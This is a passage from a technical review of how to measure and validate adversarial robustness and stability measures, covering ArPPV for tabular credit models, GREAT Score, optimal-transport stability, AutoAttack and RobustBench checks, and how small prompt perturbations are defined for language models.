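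The ranking of real models can also change with the threshold. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. Adversarial training had the lowest error of the four at a threshold of 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%), where the best method was the one that had ranked third at 1/255. Yet of the 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness that they checked, 12 reported results for only one threshold.

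A curve can also show that a model was tuned to the test. For one training method, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST curves changed slope at about the radius used in training, which suggests that training had pushed the boundary only just past that radius. The curves come from attacks, so the true error at each distance may be higher.

### Perturbing tabular data

Banks and insurers often use models that take a table of customer data as input, whose columns (covariates) have different units or are categories. At Wells Fargo, Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) developed a test for such models in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. The test perturbs each row K times and takes the root mean square of the resulting changes in the prediction. It then averages these values over all rows to get the model's score, ArPPV (average root perturbed prediction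 volatility). A higher score means less stability.

For a numerical variable j, the change is

Δx_j = ε_j · b · σ_j

Here σ_j is the variable's standard deviation in the data, b is a budget such as 0.05, and the ε_j are Gaussian numbers with the same correlations as the variables. If two monthly bills usually rise together, their perturbations usually do too. Prakash and colleagues also offer an adaptive version, with less noise where the data are dense and more where they are sparse. They clip values that leave the observed range and round integer variables. Rounding cancels any noise below 0.5, so they enlarge the noise for those variables.

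Multiplying by σ_j removes the dependence on units, but σ_j measures how much customers differ, not how uncertain one customer's value is. For example, bills vary greatly between customers, but a bank knows each one exactly.

Categories have no natural distance, so Prakash and colleagues define one using the outcome the model predicts. In their data on credit card customers in Taiwan, the default rate was 23.5% for customers with a university education, 25.6% for high school, 19.7% for graduate school and 7.7% for "others". The distance between two categories is the difference between their rates, divided by the largest such difference for that variable. The distance from "university" is 0.12 to "high school" and 0.88 to "others". Prakash and colleagues add up the distances for all the categorical variables, and allow a row to change only to a combination that occurs in the training data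 and whose total distance from the row is at most b times the number of categorical variables.

This treats groups with similar default rates as similar, even if they have little else in common. It can also prevent a variable from ever changing. The case study used three categorical variables (sex, education and marital status) and a budget of 0.2, so the total distance could be at most 0.6. Sex has two values, which are at distance 1 from each other, so it could never change.

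The case study compared three models that predict default. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. The ArPPV columns show results for correlated noise applied only to the numerical variables, with a budget of 0.05.

| Model | Test AUC | ArPPV, ordinary noise | ArPPV, adaptive noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalised linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
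| Boosted trees (XGB) | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

These numbers are useful only for comparing models. A typical change of 0.42 in a probability would be implausibly large for such small noise, so the scores may be on another scale, such as log-odds.

The linear model is the most stable here, and the trees are the least stable. When Prakash and colleagues perturbed only the categorical variables, the trees were the most stable and the neural network was the least stable, because the network relied more on those variables. The network was also the least stable when they perturbed both kinds of variable together. The ranking of the trees and the network therefore depends on which variables the evaluator perturbs, which a single ArPPV would not have shown.

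The bank wanted to know whether to worry about the trees, which had the largest gap between training and test performance. To find the source of the trees' instability, Prakash and colleagues looked at the 10% of rows with the highest volatility and then perturbed one variable at a time. The most recent bill contributed the most. As it changed, the trees' predictions moved up and down in jagged steps, while the network's followed a similar trend more smoothly. Prakash and colleagues still preferred the trees, which kept the highest AUC on perturbed data.

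ArPPV measures how much predictions typically move under small random errors in the data. A model can score badly because it has learned a real steep change, such as a sharp rise in risk after a missed payment. Prakash and colleagues therefore recommend using small perturbation budgets and checking whether each steep region makes sense. Because ArPPV averages over rows and perturbations, it can also hide a rare, very large jump. The researchers suggest the maximum change as an alternative, but with 100 random perturbations per row it falls short of a true worst case.

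### GREAT Score

A test set is only a sample of the inputs that a model might receive. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) draws additional inputs from a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector called a latent code into a realistic image. The generative model only supplies images for testing an ordinary classifier.

For a generated image of class c, the local score is

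g = √(π/2) · max(p_c − max_{k≠c} p_k, 0)

The score g for a single image is 1.25 times the gap between the classifier's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class, or zero if the classifier is wrong. The GREAT Score is the mean of g over a set of generated images, of which Li and colleagues used 500. Computing it requires only black-box access and one forward pass per image, which took at most 0.04 seconds, compared with 4 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack.

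The first of Li and colleagues' two guarantees is that the expected score is a lower bound on the average ℓ2 minimal distortion over the generator's images, but classifiers A and B from the earlier sections are a counterexample. Both give x₀ probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so both have a local score of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.00, but A's distance to the boundary is 0.44. If the generator always produced x₀, A's GREAT Score would be more than twice its average minimal distortion.

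The proof in GREAT Score mistakenly applies a bound on the effect of shifting the latent code to perturbations of the generated image. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, its average over standard Gaussian noise changes by at most √(2/π) times the distance the noise is shifted. In GREAT Score, that noise is the latent code. The classifier's output can change much faster than this when the image itself is perturbed.

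The second guarantee concerns sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean over n images is within ε of its expected value if

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ)/ε²

For 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 32,000 images. With 500 images, it guarantees only that the error is below 0.8, and the score itself can't exceed 1.25. The formula is very conservative. For the same 500 images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, limits the error to about 0.08.

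The GREAT Score experiments compared the scores with attacks on 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Every model's score was below its average distance under the CW attack, as a lower bound should be. This was an easy test, because those distances were all above 1.08 and the highest score was 0.58. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in the original CLEVER experiments had an average CW distance of 0.195, and a confident classifier's GREAT Score could easily exceed that.

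Li and colleagues also measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Calibration here means choosing a temperature so that the scores rank the models as the CW attack does. The temperature is a constant that makes the output probabilities more or less extreme.

| Rankings compared | Before calibration | After calibration |
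| --- | --- | --- |
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the same generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The 0.90 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Calibration requires running an attack on every model, which gives up the method's main advantage. Li and colleagues also tried four kinds of output layer and adopted the one that correlated best with RobustBench. The best correlations for the four ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Calibration also raised one model's score from 0.124 to 1.116, even though changing the temperature doesn't move the decision boundary. On ImageNet, they report a correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench, but for only five models.

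The generated images also seem easier than real ones. Under AutoAttack, all 17 models were 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate on the generated images than on the CIFAR-10 test set. A generator that rarely produces unusual images will leave out some of the inputs on which a classifier is most fragile.

A generator lets an evaluator request images of a particular group. Li and colleagues tested six online services that guess gender from a face, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. DeepFace, for example, scored 0.763 with glasses and 0.969 without. Under a black-box attack, its accuracy was also lower with glasses, at 65.8% compared with 89.0% without. *GF-Score* (2026) similarly splits the scores of the 17 CIFAR-10 models by class. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes, so the model with the best mean score could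 be one whose robustness varies more between classes.

The GREAT Score measures how confidently a classifier gives the right answer on typical generated images. It takes little compute and can give a first ranking of similar models, but it is misleading if read as a safe perturbation size or used to compare models that differ in how extreme their probabilities are.

### How far the data must shift

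In deployment, individual values may be wrong, and the mix of cases may differ from the test set's. Blanchet and colleagues' stability criterion covers both. It is the size of the smallest change to the dataset that raises the average loss to a threshold r.

The cost comes from optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the least total cost of moving probability from one to the other. Each of the n examples starts at x̂_i with weight 1, and may move to x_i and receive a new weight w_i. Its label stays fixed. The total cost is

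(1/n) Σ_i [θ₁ w_i ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² + θ₂ φ(w_i)], where φ(w) = w ln w − w + 1

The weights must average 1, and the weighted average loss must reach r. The function φ is zero at w = 1 and grows as w moves away from 1. A weight of 2 makes an example count twice, as if such cases had become twice as common.

The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set the penalties for changing the data's values and weights, respectively. If θ₁ is infinite, no value can change, and the criterion measures only stability to shifts between subpopulations. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights are fixed, and it measures only stability to corrupted values. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

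Searching over all possible distributions looks hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent dual form with a single unknown, h, which acts as a price for loss:

max over h ≥ 0 of: h·r − θ₂ ln[(1/n) Σ_i exp(ℓ_i(h)/θ₂)]

ℓ_i(h) = max over x of: h·loss(x, y_i) − θ₁‖x − x̂_i‖²

For a given h, the evaluator searches separately for the change to each example that most increases the loss, minus a penalty for distance. This is an adversarial attack with a distance penalty instead of a fixed radius. Examples with a larger penalized increase receive exponentially larger weights. The evaluator then adjusts h until the average loss reaches r. For a deep network, the search for changes uses gradient ascent and may miss the best attack, which makes the model look more stable than it is.

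If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i(h) becomes max(h − θ₁d_i², 0), where d_i is the example's minimal distortion (zero if the model already gets it wrong). The criterion is then another way to summarise the distances at the start of this section. With θ₁ = 1 and fixed weights, the smallest perturbation that reaches an error rate of r pushes the most fragile examples across the boundary. For an error rate of 20%, the criterion is 0.002 for classifier C and 0.032 for D, so D is more stable. For 50%, it is 0.302 for C and 0.080 for D, so C is more stable. The choice of r can therefore reverse the ranking, as the choice of a distance threshold can.

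If only the examples' weights can change, the smallest shift under the same loss makes all the misclassified examples more common by the same factor, and its size depends only on r and the original error rate. Two models with the same accuracy therefore always get the same score, and a model with no errors on the dataset is scored as infinitely stable. A loss that varies with the model's confidence avoids this.

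Blanchet and colleagues used such a loss, cross-entropy, to compare small neural networks that predict whether a Californian earns over $50,000. They used data from 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. Adversarial training gave the most stable network when the stability measure put a small penalty on corrupting values. When the penalty on reweighting was small, tilted training, which emphasises the examples with the highest loss, gave the most stable network. Both methods gave more stable networks than ordinary training, and the pattern was similar for predicting public health insurance and COVID-19 deaths.

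The income threshold, though, was a loss of 3.0, which is the loss of a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 5%. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The comparison therefore shows how much change it takes to make a network fail almost completely. Testing for a modest decline would require a much lower threshold, and the networks might rank differently at that level.

The criterion can also test one input variable at a time by holding the others fixed. With a threshold of 40% errors, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25, the income models were notably sensitive to the variable that marks a person as American Indian. The network's accuracy was about 82% overall but 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training that perturbed only the American Indian variable improved the worst group's accuracy more than training that perturbed all the racial variables.

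The models that predicted deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil were very sensitive to age. A logistic model tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old regardless of symptoms. Training a separate logistic model for each of the two age groups improved the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for both groups. But age does affect the risk of death, so high sensitivity only identifies a variable to investigate. The distance also allows any numeric value, so a race indicator that should only be 0 or 1 may move to 0.3.

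*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists stability among the properties to examine when no test data from the new setting exist. If labelled data from that setting are available, testing the model on them is more direct, because the smallest shift that would harm the model may never happen.

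## Checking a measure on classifiers

The GREAT Score came with a proof and CLEVER with a well-fitting curve, but both can exceed the distance they are meant to bound. To catch such errors, evaluators have to compare a measure with something other than its own theory. The table lists the tests in the order to run them, starting with those that require the least effort and are most exact.

| Test | What failing it shows | What passing it leaves open |
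| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple classifiers with known answers | The formula or the code is wrong for its purpose | Whether it works on deep networks |
| Small networks with exact distances from a verifier | The estimate breaks down on curved boundaries | Whether it works on large networks |
| Model rankings from strong attacks | The measure doesn't follow worst-case stability | Whether confidence or accuracy explains the agreement |
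| Perturbations that played no part in computing the measure | It applies only to a narrow set of perturbations | Perturbations that nobody tried |
| Changes to the parts of an input that it marks as fragile | It can't locate fragility | Whether the overall score is right |

All of these tests also need controls for confidence, units, random seeds and sampling error.

### Known answers

The best synthetic cases are easy to work out by hand and awkward for the measure. Each of these exposes a problem with a published method:

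| Test case | Correct answer | Method that misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers A and B at x₀ | A's boundary is ten times as close | FI, which is 0.11 for both |
| Classifier A with its weights and constant multiplied by ten | The boundary doesn't move | λ, which falls from 2.25 to almost zero |
| A fragile network behind a fine staircase | The network is still fragile | CLEVER, which rises to its cap |
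| An input with narrow bands of another class on either side | The persistence is 0.048 | Bisection, which returns 1.25 |

Whether a miss counts as a failure depends on what the measure is for. λ correctly measures how fast A's probabilities change, and is wrong only when used to estimate the distance from the boundary.

Trained networks have more complicated boundaries, so the next step is to train a few small ones and compute exact minimal distortions with a verifier. The evaluator should compare these with the measure image by image, because a measure can have the right average and still rank the images in the wrong order. If the measure is supposed to be a lower bound, the evaluator should also report how often it exceeds the exact distance.

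Verifiers run out of time on some images. Dropping those images could make the test too easy, since the measure may do worst on them. It is safer to keep them and use the best known lower and upper bounds in place of the exact distance. The test should also include ordinarily trained networks, because a measure may work unusually well on networks trained to be easy to verify.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

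For larger networks, the usual reference is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The result depends heavily on the attack's settings. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make the measurement more reliable. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed robust did much worse under stricter evaluation.

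AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

1. Auto-PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size.
2. A second version of Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong classes and uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio. Multiplying every logit by the same constant doesn't change this loss, so extreme confidence can't flatten its gradient.
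3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen class.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches and needs only black-box access, so masked gradients don't mislead it.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop to make a prediction. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

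In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of unchanged images and 73.71% under adversarial ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scored 44.04% under attack, and a network with standard training scored zero. The newest entries were from 2024, but researchers still regularly use AutoAttack to test new defences.

Making a model robust also still lowers its accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. None of the robust models was more accurate on unchanged images, and the directly matched ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate.

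AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which someone designs or adjusts for a particular defence, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Some of the corrections are large:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, added to the top network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
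| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples made on the network it was built from |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | More restarts, including 30 of Square Attack |

MeanSparse would rank first by its AutoAttack score but ranks second after the correction. The same thing happened on the CIFAR-100 RobustBench leaderboard, where BPDA cut another MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. Stable Neural ODE drops from fifth place to sixteenth. So when a measure disagrees with AutoAttack about a model, the measure could be right, and an adaptive attack is the way to check.

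### Comparing a measure's ranking with an attack's

A measure can have a high rank correlation with robust accuracy even if it only separates very robust models from much less robust ones. Suppose five of ten models are adversarially trained and far more robust than the other five. A measure that separates the two groups but orders the models at random within each group would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 with robust accuracy. The evaluator should therefore also report the correlation within each group.

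Strong attacks reduce the robust accuracy of nearly all ordinarily trained models to zero, which makes the models hard to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared two attack protocols on a large collection of image classifiers. Under the standard protocol, robust accuracy averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Under AutoAttack, the average fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03, while a few adversarially trained models stayed around 0.6 to 0.7. The rank correlation between the two protocols was only 0.64. For fragile models, minimal distortion is a better reference than robust accuracy at the usual radius, because it still distinguishes a model that fails at 1/255 from one that fails at 4/255.

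The reference ranking also varies with the images and the radius. Li and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between AutoAttack's rankings at radii of 0.3 and 0.7 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, rankings from random samples of 10,000 images had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 50,000. For their 17 CIFAR-10 models, the rankings on test images and on generated images had a correlation of 0.73. It makes little sense to expect a new measure's ranking to match AutoAttack's more closely than AutoAttack's own rankings match each other.

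### Perturbations that the measure didn't use

If a measure comes from ℓ2 gradients and the evaluator checks it with an ℓ2 attack, the measure and the attack will agree partly because both use the same norm. The evaluator learns more by testing whether the measure predicts failures under attacks in other norms, or under blur, fog or rotation.

A perfect measure of one kind of stability can still misrank networks on another kind. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinarily trained network was 74.4% accurate, and three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks were 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% accurate. An exact ranking by ℓ∞ robustness would have put the ordinarily trained network last, even though it was the most accurate in fog. Across all the corruptions in that dataset, though, adversarial training helps on average.

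Rankings can change just as much between norms. Scionis and colleagues scored 20 CIFAR-10 models by the area under their robustness curves, relative to the best result any model achieved on each image. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks came first under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. One trained against ℓ1 attacks was in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th under ℓ∞. A measure that fails on a new kind of perturbation may still be useful, but only for the kind it was built for.

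*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that, for models trained on ImageNet, its spectral robustness score correlated with errors under white noise, Gaussian blur and two gradient attacks. Differences in accuracy could also explain this correlation, because more accurate models tend to make fewer errors of every kind. An evaluator can check this by testing whether the correlation remains among models of similar accuracy.

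### Changing the parts marked as fragile

Some measures, such as FI, produce a map that scores each pixel of an image. To test the map, an evaluator perturbs the highest-scoring pixels, separately perturbs an equal number of random pixels by the same amount, and compares how often the prediction changes. Repeating the test on the pixels with the largest gradients shows whether the measure improves on a much simpler method.

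The random pixels should be comparable to the pixels the measure marks. If the measure marks a compact patch on the object, scattered background pixels are too weak a comparison, so the random patches should have the same shape and also lie on the object. Blacking out a patch is a poor test of stability under small changes because the network may react to the black square itself, so it is better to add noise of the expected size.

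The check also needs more than the two images Shu and Zhu tried. With only two, a marked pixel no better than a random one would still come out ahead in both comparisons by chance a quarter of the time.

### Whether the measure adds anything to confidence

Confidence is the most important control, because it predicts many failures and takes one forward pass to compute. Suppose an evaluator tests a measure on 200 images. The model gives its predicted class a probability of about 0.95 on half of them and about 0.6 on the other half. The measure flags 100 images as fragile. The evaluator then adds noise to all 200 and counts how many predictions change.

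| Images | Changed, flagged images | Changed, other images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Unsure | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Across all the images, flagged predictions change more than twice as often as the others, but among images with similar confidence, they change no more often. The measure seems to work only because it mostly flags low-confidence predictions, which change more often anyway. The Jacobian norm could easily produce this pattern, since for two classes it contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is about five times as large at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.95.

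The remedy is to compare images within narrow bands of confidence, as in the table. The evaluator can also predict failures from confidence alone, then add the measure as a second predictor and see whether predictions on new images improve. If they don't, there is no reason to compute the measure, even though it isn't wrong.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. The GREAT Score depends only on how confidently a model gives the right answer, yet its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66 before calibration. A correlation of 0.6 for a new measure on the same 17 models would therefore not show that the measure captures anything more than confidence.

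Another quick check is to multiply all of a model's logits by a constant, which changes the model's confidence but should not change a measure of distance to the decision boundary. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) instead splits robustness into the margin a model starts with and the amount an attack takes away, and uses both to study how comparisons between models change as the allowed perturbation grows.

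### Units, seeds and sampling error

Units can differ even between image classifiers, because many standardise their pixels by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a model that standardises can look four times as stable as an otherwise identical model that doesn't, when the evaluator computes its gradient with respect to the standardised pixels. An evaluator can test a measure by rewriting one model in different units and checking that the same physical perturbation gets the same score.

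Random seeds can affect both the measurement and the training. Measures such as CLEVER and persistence draw random samples, so the evaluator should run them several times on the same network. Training is also random, so a difference between two networks may not hold for the methods that produced them. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gives an example from fast adversarial training. In about half of its runs, the basic method suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to strong attacks during training. Someone who trained only one network could have concluded that the method worked very well or not at all. With a safeguard added, all four runs succeeded, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points.

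Differences between methods are often no larger than the variation between random seeds. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-100 results over three seeds. At a radius of 8/255, one method scored 22.93% and another 22.68%, a gap equal to the second method's standard deviation of 0.25 points. At 32/255, the scores were 3.46% and 0.00%, with standard deviations of at most 0.14 points, so the difference is clear.

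Testing on a limited number of images introduces sampling error. For a robust accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 10,000 images, 2 points with 500 and 6 points with 50. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a model has a robust accuracy of 52% on 50 images under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The same model scores 59.53% on the full test set under all four. Its score was lower under the weaker attack because the 50 images happened to be hard.

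The third and fourth models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are only 0.52 points apart on the full test set. Testing both on the same images makes the estimate of this gap more precise, since images that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. But if the models differed on 10% of the images, the standard error of the gap would still be about 0.3 points, so their order would be uncertain.

Shortcuts can cause errors of a similar size. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which made its scores about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. This does little harm when all the models being compared are tested the same way, but it matters when someone compares such a score with one from the leaderboard.

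### Studies that compare several measures

Zhang and colleagues computed four measures for their CIFAR-10 networks besides the average λ and the CW attack. The table ranks the networks from most stable (1) to least stable (4). "Gradient measures" are the average λ, a local Lipschitz constant and the gradient norm that CLEVER uses. All three rank the networks in the same order.

| Network | Gradient measures | CW attack | Average of 1/λ | PGD attack |
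| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ViT-B-16 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DenseNet121 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average λ can to some extent replace CLEVER, and the average of 1/λ the CW attack. The evidence is weak. A random order of four networks has a 1 in 24 chance of matching a given order, and six measures give 15 pairs that could match. The three gradient measures also have so much in common that their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

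The average of λ and the average of 1/λ rank ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 differently because large values of λ dominate the first and values near zero dominate the second. For VGG16, λ averages 0.09 but 1/λ averages 97,686, so λ must be extremely small for some images. These could be the images on which the network is most confident, so the comparison needs to control for confidence.

They set aside the PGD results because the networks had been trained with a different attack. But an attack not used in training better tests whether a measure predicts new failures. Both attacks also used only 20 steps, so AutoAttack might have produced yet another ranking.

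Their results for ResNet18 on different datasets disagree even more:

| Dataset | Lipschitz constant | CW attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical images | 0.57 | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.29 | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 95.2% |

The attack succeeds most often here where the constant is smallest, although a smaller constant should mean more stability. Image size may partly explain this. A standard ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the same ℓ∞ limit allows a perturbation seven times as long in the ℓ2 norm. Comparisons of scores across datasets therefore need to account for input size.

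*RDI* (2025) tests more models but compares fewer measures. It proposes a score based on statistics of a model's features and compares it with an earlier score, ROBY, on five image datasets and one speech dataset. Across the models, RDI followed a similar trend to average accuracy under four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes RDI in a set of quick checks to run before a full attack, and tests the checks on ten RobustBench models whose robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%. Because this range is wide, these models are easier to rank correctly than the top ten, which span only about 6 points.

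The largest comparison is in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which correlates 106 benchmark scores with robust accuracy at three perturbation sizes. The benchmarks cover similarity to brain activity and human behaviour, and performance on engineering tasks. The correlations varied widely, and many of the strongest positive ones came from benchmarks related to texture. With 318 correlations, about 16 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none were real, so the strongest ones need checking on new models.

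### Why the tests use images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Images suit stability measures well because every pixel has the same unit, a small change rarely alters the correct label, and gradients with respect to pixels are easy to compute. Yu and colleagues note that images also offer many natural and meaningful kinds of shift, such as a new style, background or camera location, and that text datasets have received less study. RobustBench also offers dozens of robust image models for download, so researchers can test a new measure without training their own models.

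The standard tests don't show whether a measure works on inputs with different units, categories with no natural distance, or sentences. Bell and colleagues, for example, tested persistence on images. Persistence uses Gaussian noise, which has no obvious meaning for a category such as a customer's marital status.

Even for images, robust accuracy doesn't measure whether a model categorizes them as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 top-ranked ImageNet models from RobustBench with human judgments of 1,008 images. The models agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of the judgments, well below the maximum of 85.9% to 88.1% set by the consistency of the human answers. More robust models didn't agree with people more; the six correlations between robustness and agreement ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant.

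## Defining small changes and stable outputs for generated text

A classifier picks one of a fixed set of classes, so it is easy to tell whether its prediction has changed. A language model writes an answer of any length, and two answers can give the same advice in different words. Its input is also text, which has no equivalent of making every pixel in an image slightly brighter. For language models, an evaluator therefore has to decide anew which inputs count as close, what counts as a change in the output, and how to summarise the changes.

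### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, and the model converts each token into an embedding, a vector that it learned in training. From these embeddings it computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Dividing the logits by the temperature and applying softmax gives each token's probability of coming next.

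A lower temperature makes the choice less random. If only two tokens were possible and their logits were 2 and 1, the more likely one would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

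Each step is a classification with one class per token, so the measures for classifiers apply to a single step. But every new token becomes part of the input for the next one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) · P(y₂|x, y₁) · … · P(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The output distribution consists of these probabilities for all possible answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that nobody can list them all in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible sequences of 200 tokens.

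### Small changes to a prompt

Researchers use several kinds of perturbation for text, and some of them don't correspond to anything a user could send.

| Perturbation | Could a user send it? | Does the meaning stay the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise on the embeddings | No | Unclear, because the result isn't text |
| Another tokenisation of the same text | Only with control over the tokens | Yes |
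| Replaced, added or deleted tokens | Usually | Often not |
| Typing errors | Yes | Usually |
| Paraphrases | Yes | It should, but someone has to check |

Embeddings are vectors, so an evaluator can add Gaussian noise to them and compute persistence or a Jacobian norm much as for an image. But the vocabulary has a finite set of embeddings, and a noisy vector almost never matches one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, argue that a model that is fragile to changes in its embedding weights must also be fragile to changes in its input, because some change to the input has the same effect. However, the changed input is generally a weighted mixture of many tokens, so the argument doesn't show that any typed prompt would cause the same failure.

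An alternative tokenisation changes how a text is split into tokens but not the text itself, so the correct answer stays the same. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution". The tokeniser normally encodes it as one token, but the vocabulary also allows "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten single letters. Typed text always gets the standard tokenisation, so only someone who can supply tokens directly can use the alternatives.

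Steger and colleagues found that random tokenisations reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8% after ordinary training. The tasks tested knowledge of the letters within words, so they are probably unusually sensitive to how words are split. With a larger Llama model and about three splits for every original token, accuracy fell by 11.5 percentage points on one of these tasks but by only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general multiple-choice benchmarks.

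For edits that change the text, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, lists three distances:

- The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two equally long token sequences differ. Maloyan suggests a limit of 1 to 5.
- The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. He suggests a limit of 1 to 10.
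- The semantic distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent meaning. He suggests a limit of 0.05 to 0.2.

Token distances can be badly out of proportion to how much a reader would notice. In the "revolution" example, swapping two letters to make "revolutoin" makes the tokeniser use eight tokens ("re", "v", "ol" and five single letters). The Levenshtein distance is therefore 8 for a typo most readers would barely notice, while the distance for adding the word "not" is usually 1. Counting edited characters fixes this case, but a paraphrase may still count as a large change because it shares few characters with the original.

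The semantic distance handles paraphrases better, but it depends on the model that computes the embeddings. Maloyan warns that these models measure closeness differently, especially in specialised fields. Two measurements are comparable only if they use the same embedding model.

### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

Suppose someone asks a model which mushrooms on a list are safe to eat, then adds "not" before "safe". This one-word change reverses the correct answer. Similarly, one extra character changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. Even the smallest token neighbourhood can therefore contain prompts that should get a different answer, and a stability measure that ignores this gives a model a higher score for missing the "not".

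Consider two models tested on equal numbers of paraphrases and negations:

| | Model E | Model F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer stays the same after a paraphrase | 98% | 95% |
| Answer changes after a negation | 20% | 90% |
| Answer stays the same, all edits | 89% | 52.5% |
| Answer responds as it should, all edits | 59% | 92.5% |

Model E looks far more stable if the evaluator pools the edits, mostly because it ignores negations. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting one rate for edits that should not change the answer and another for edits that should. Someone has to sort the edits, by hand or with another model, and sorting mistakes will look like mistakes by the model under test.

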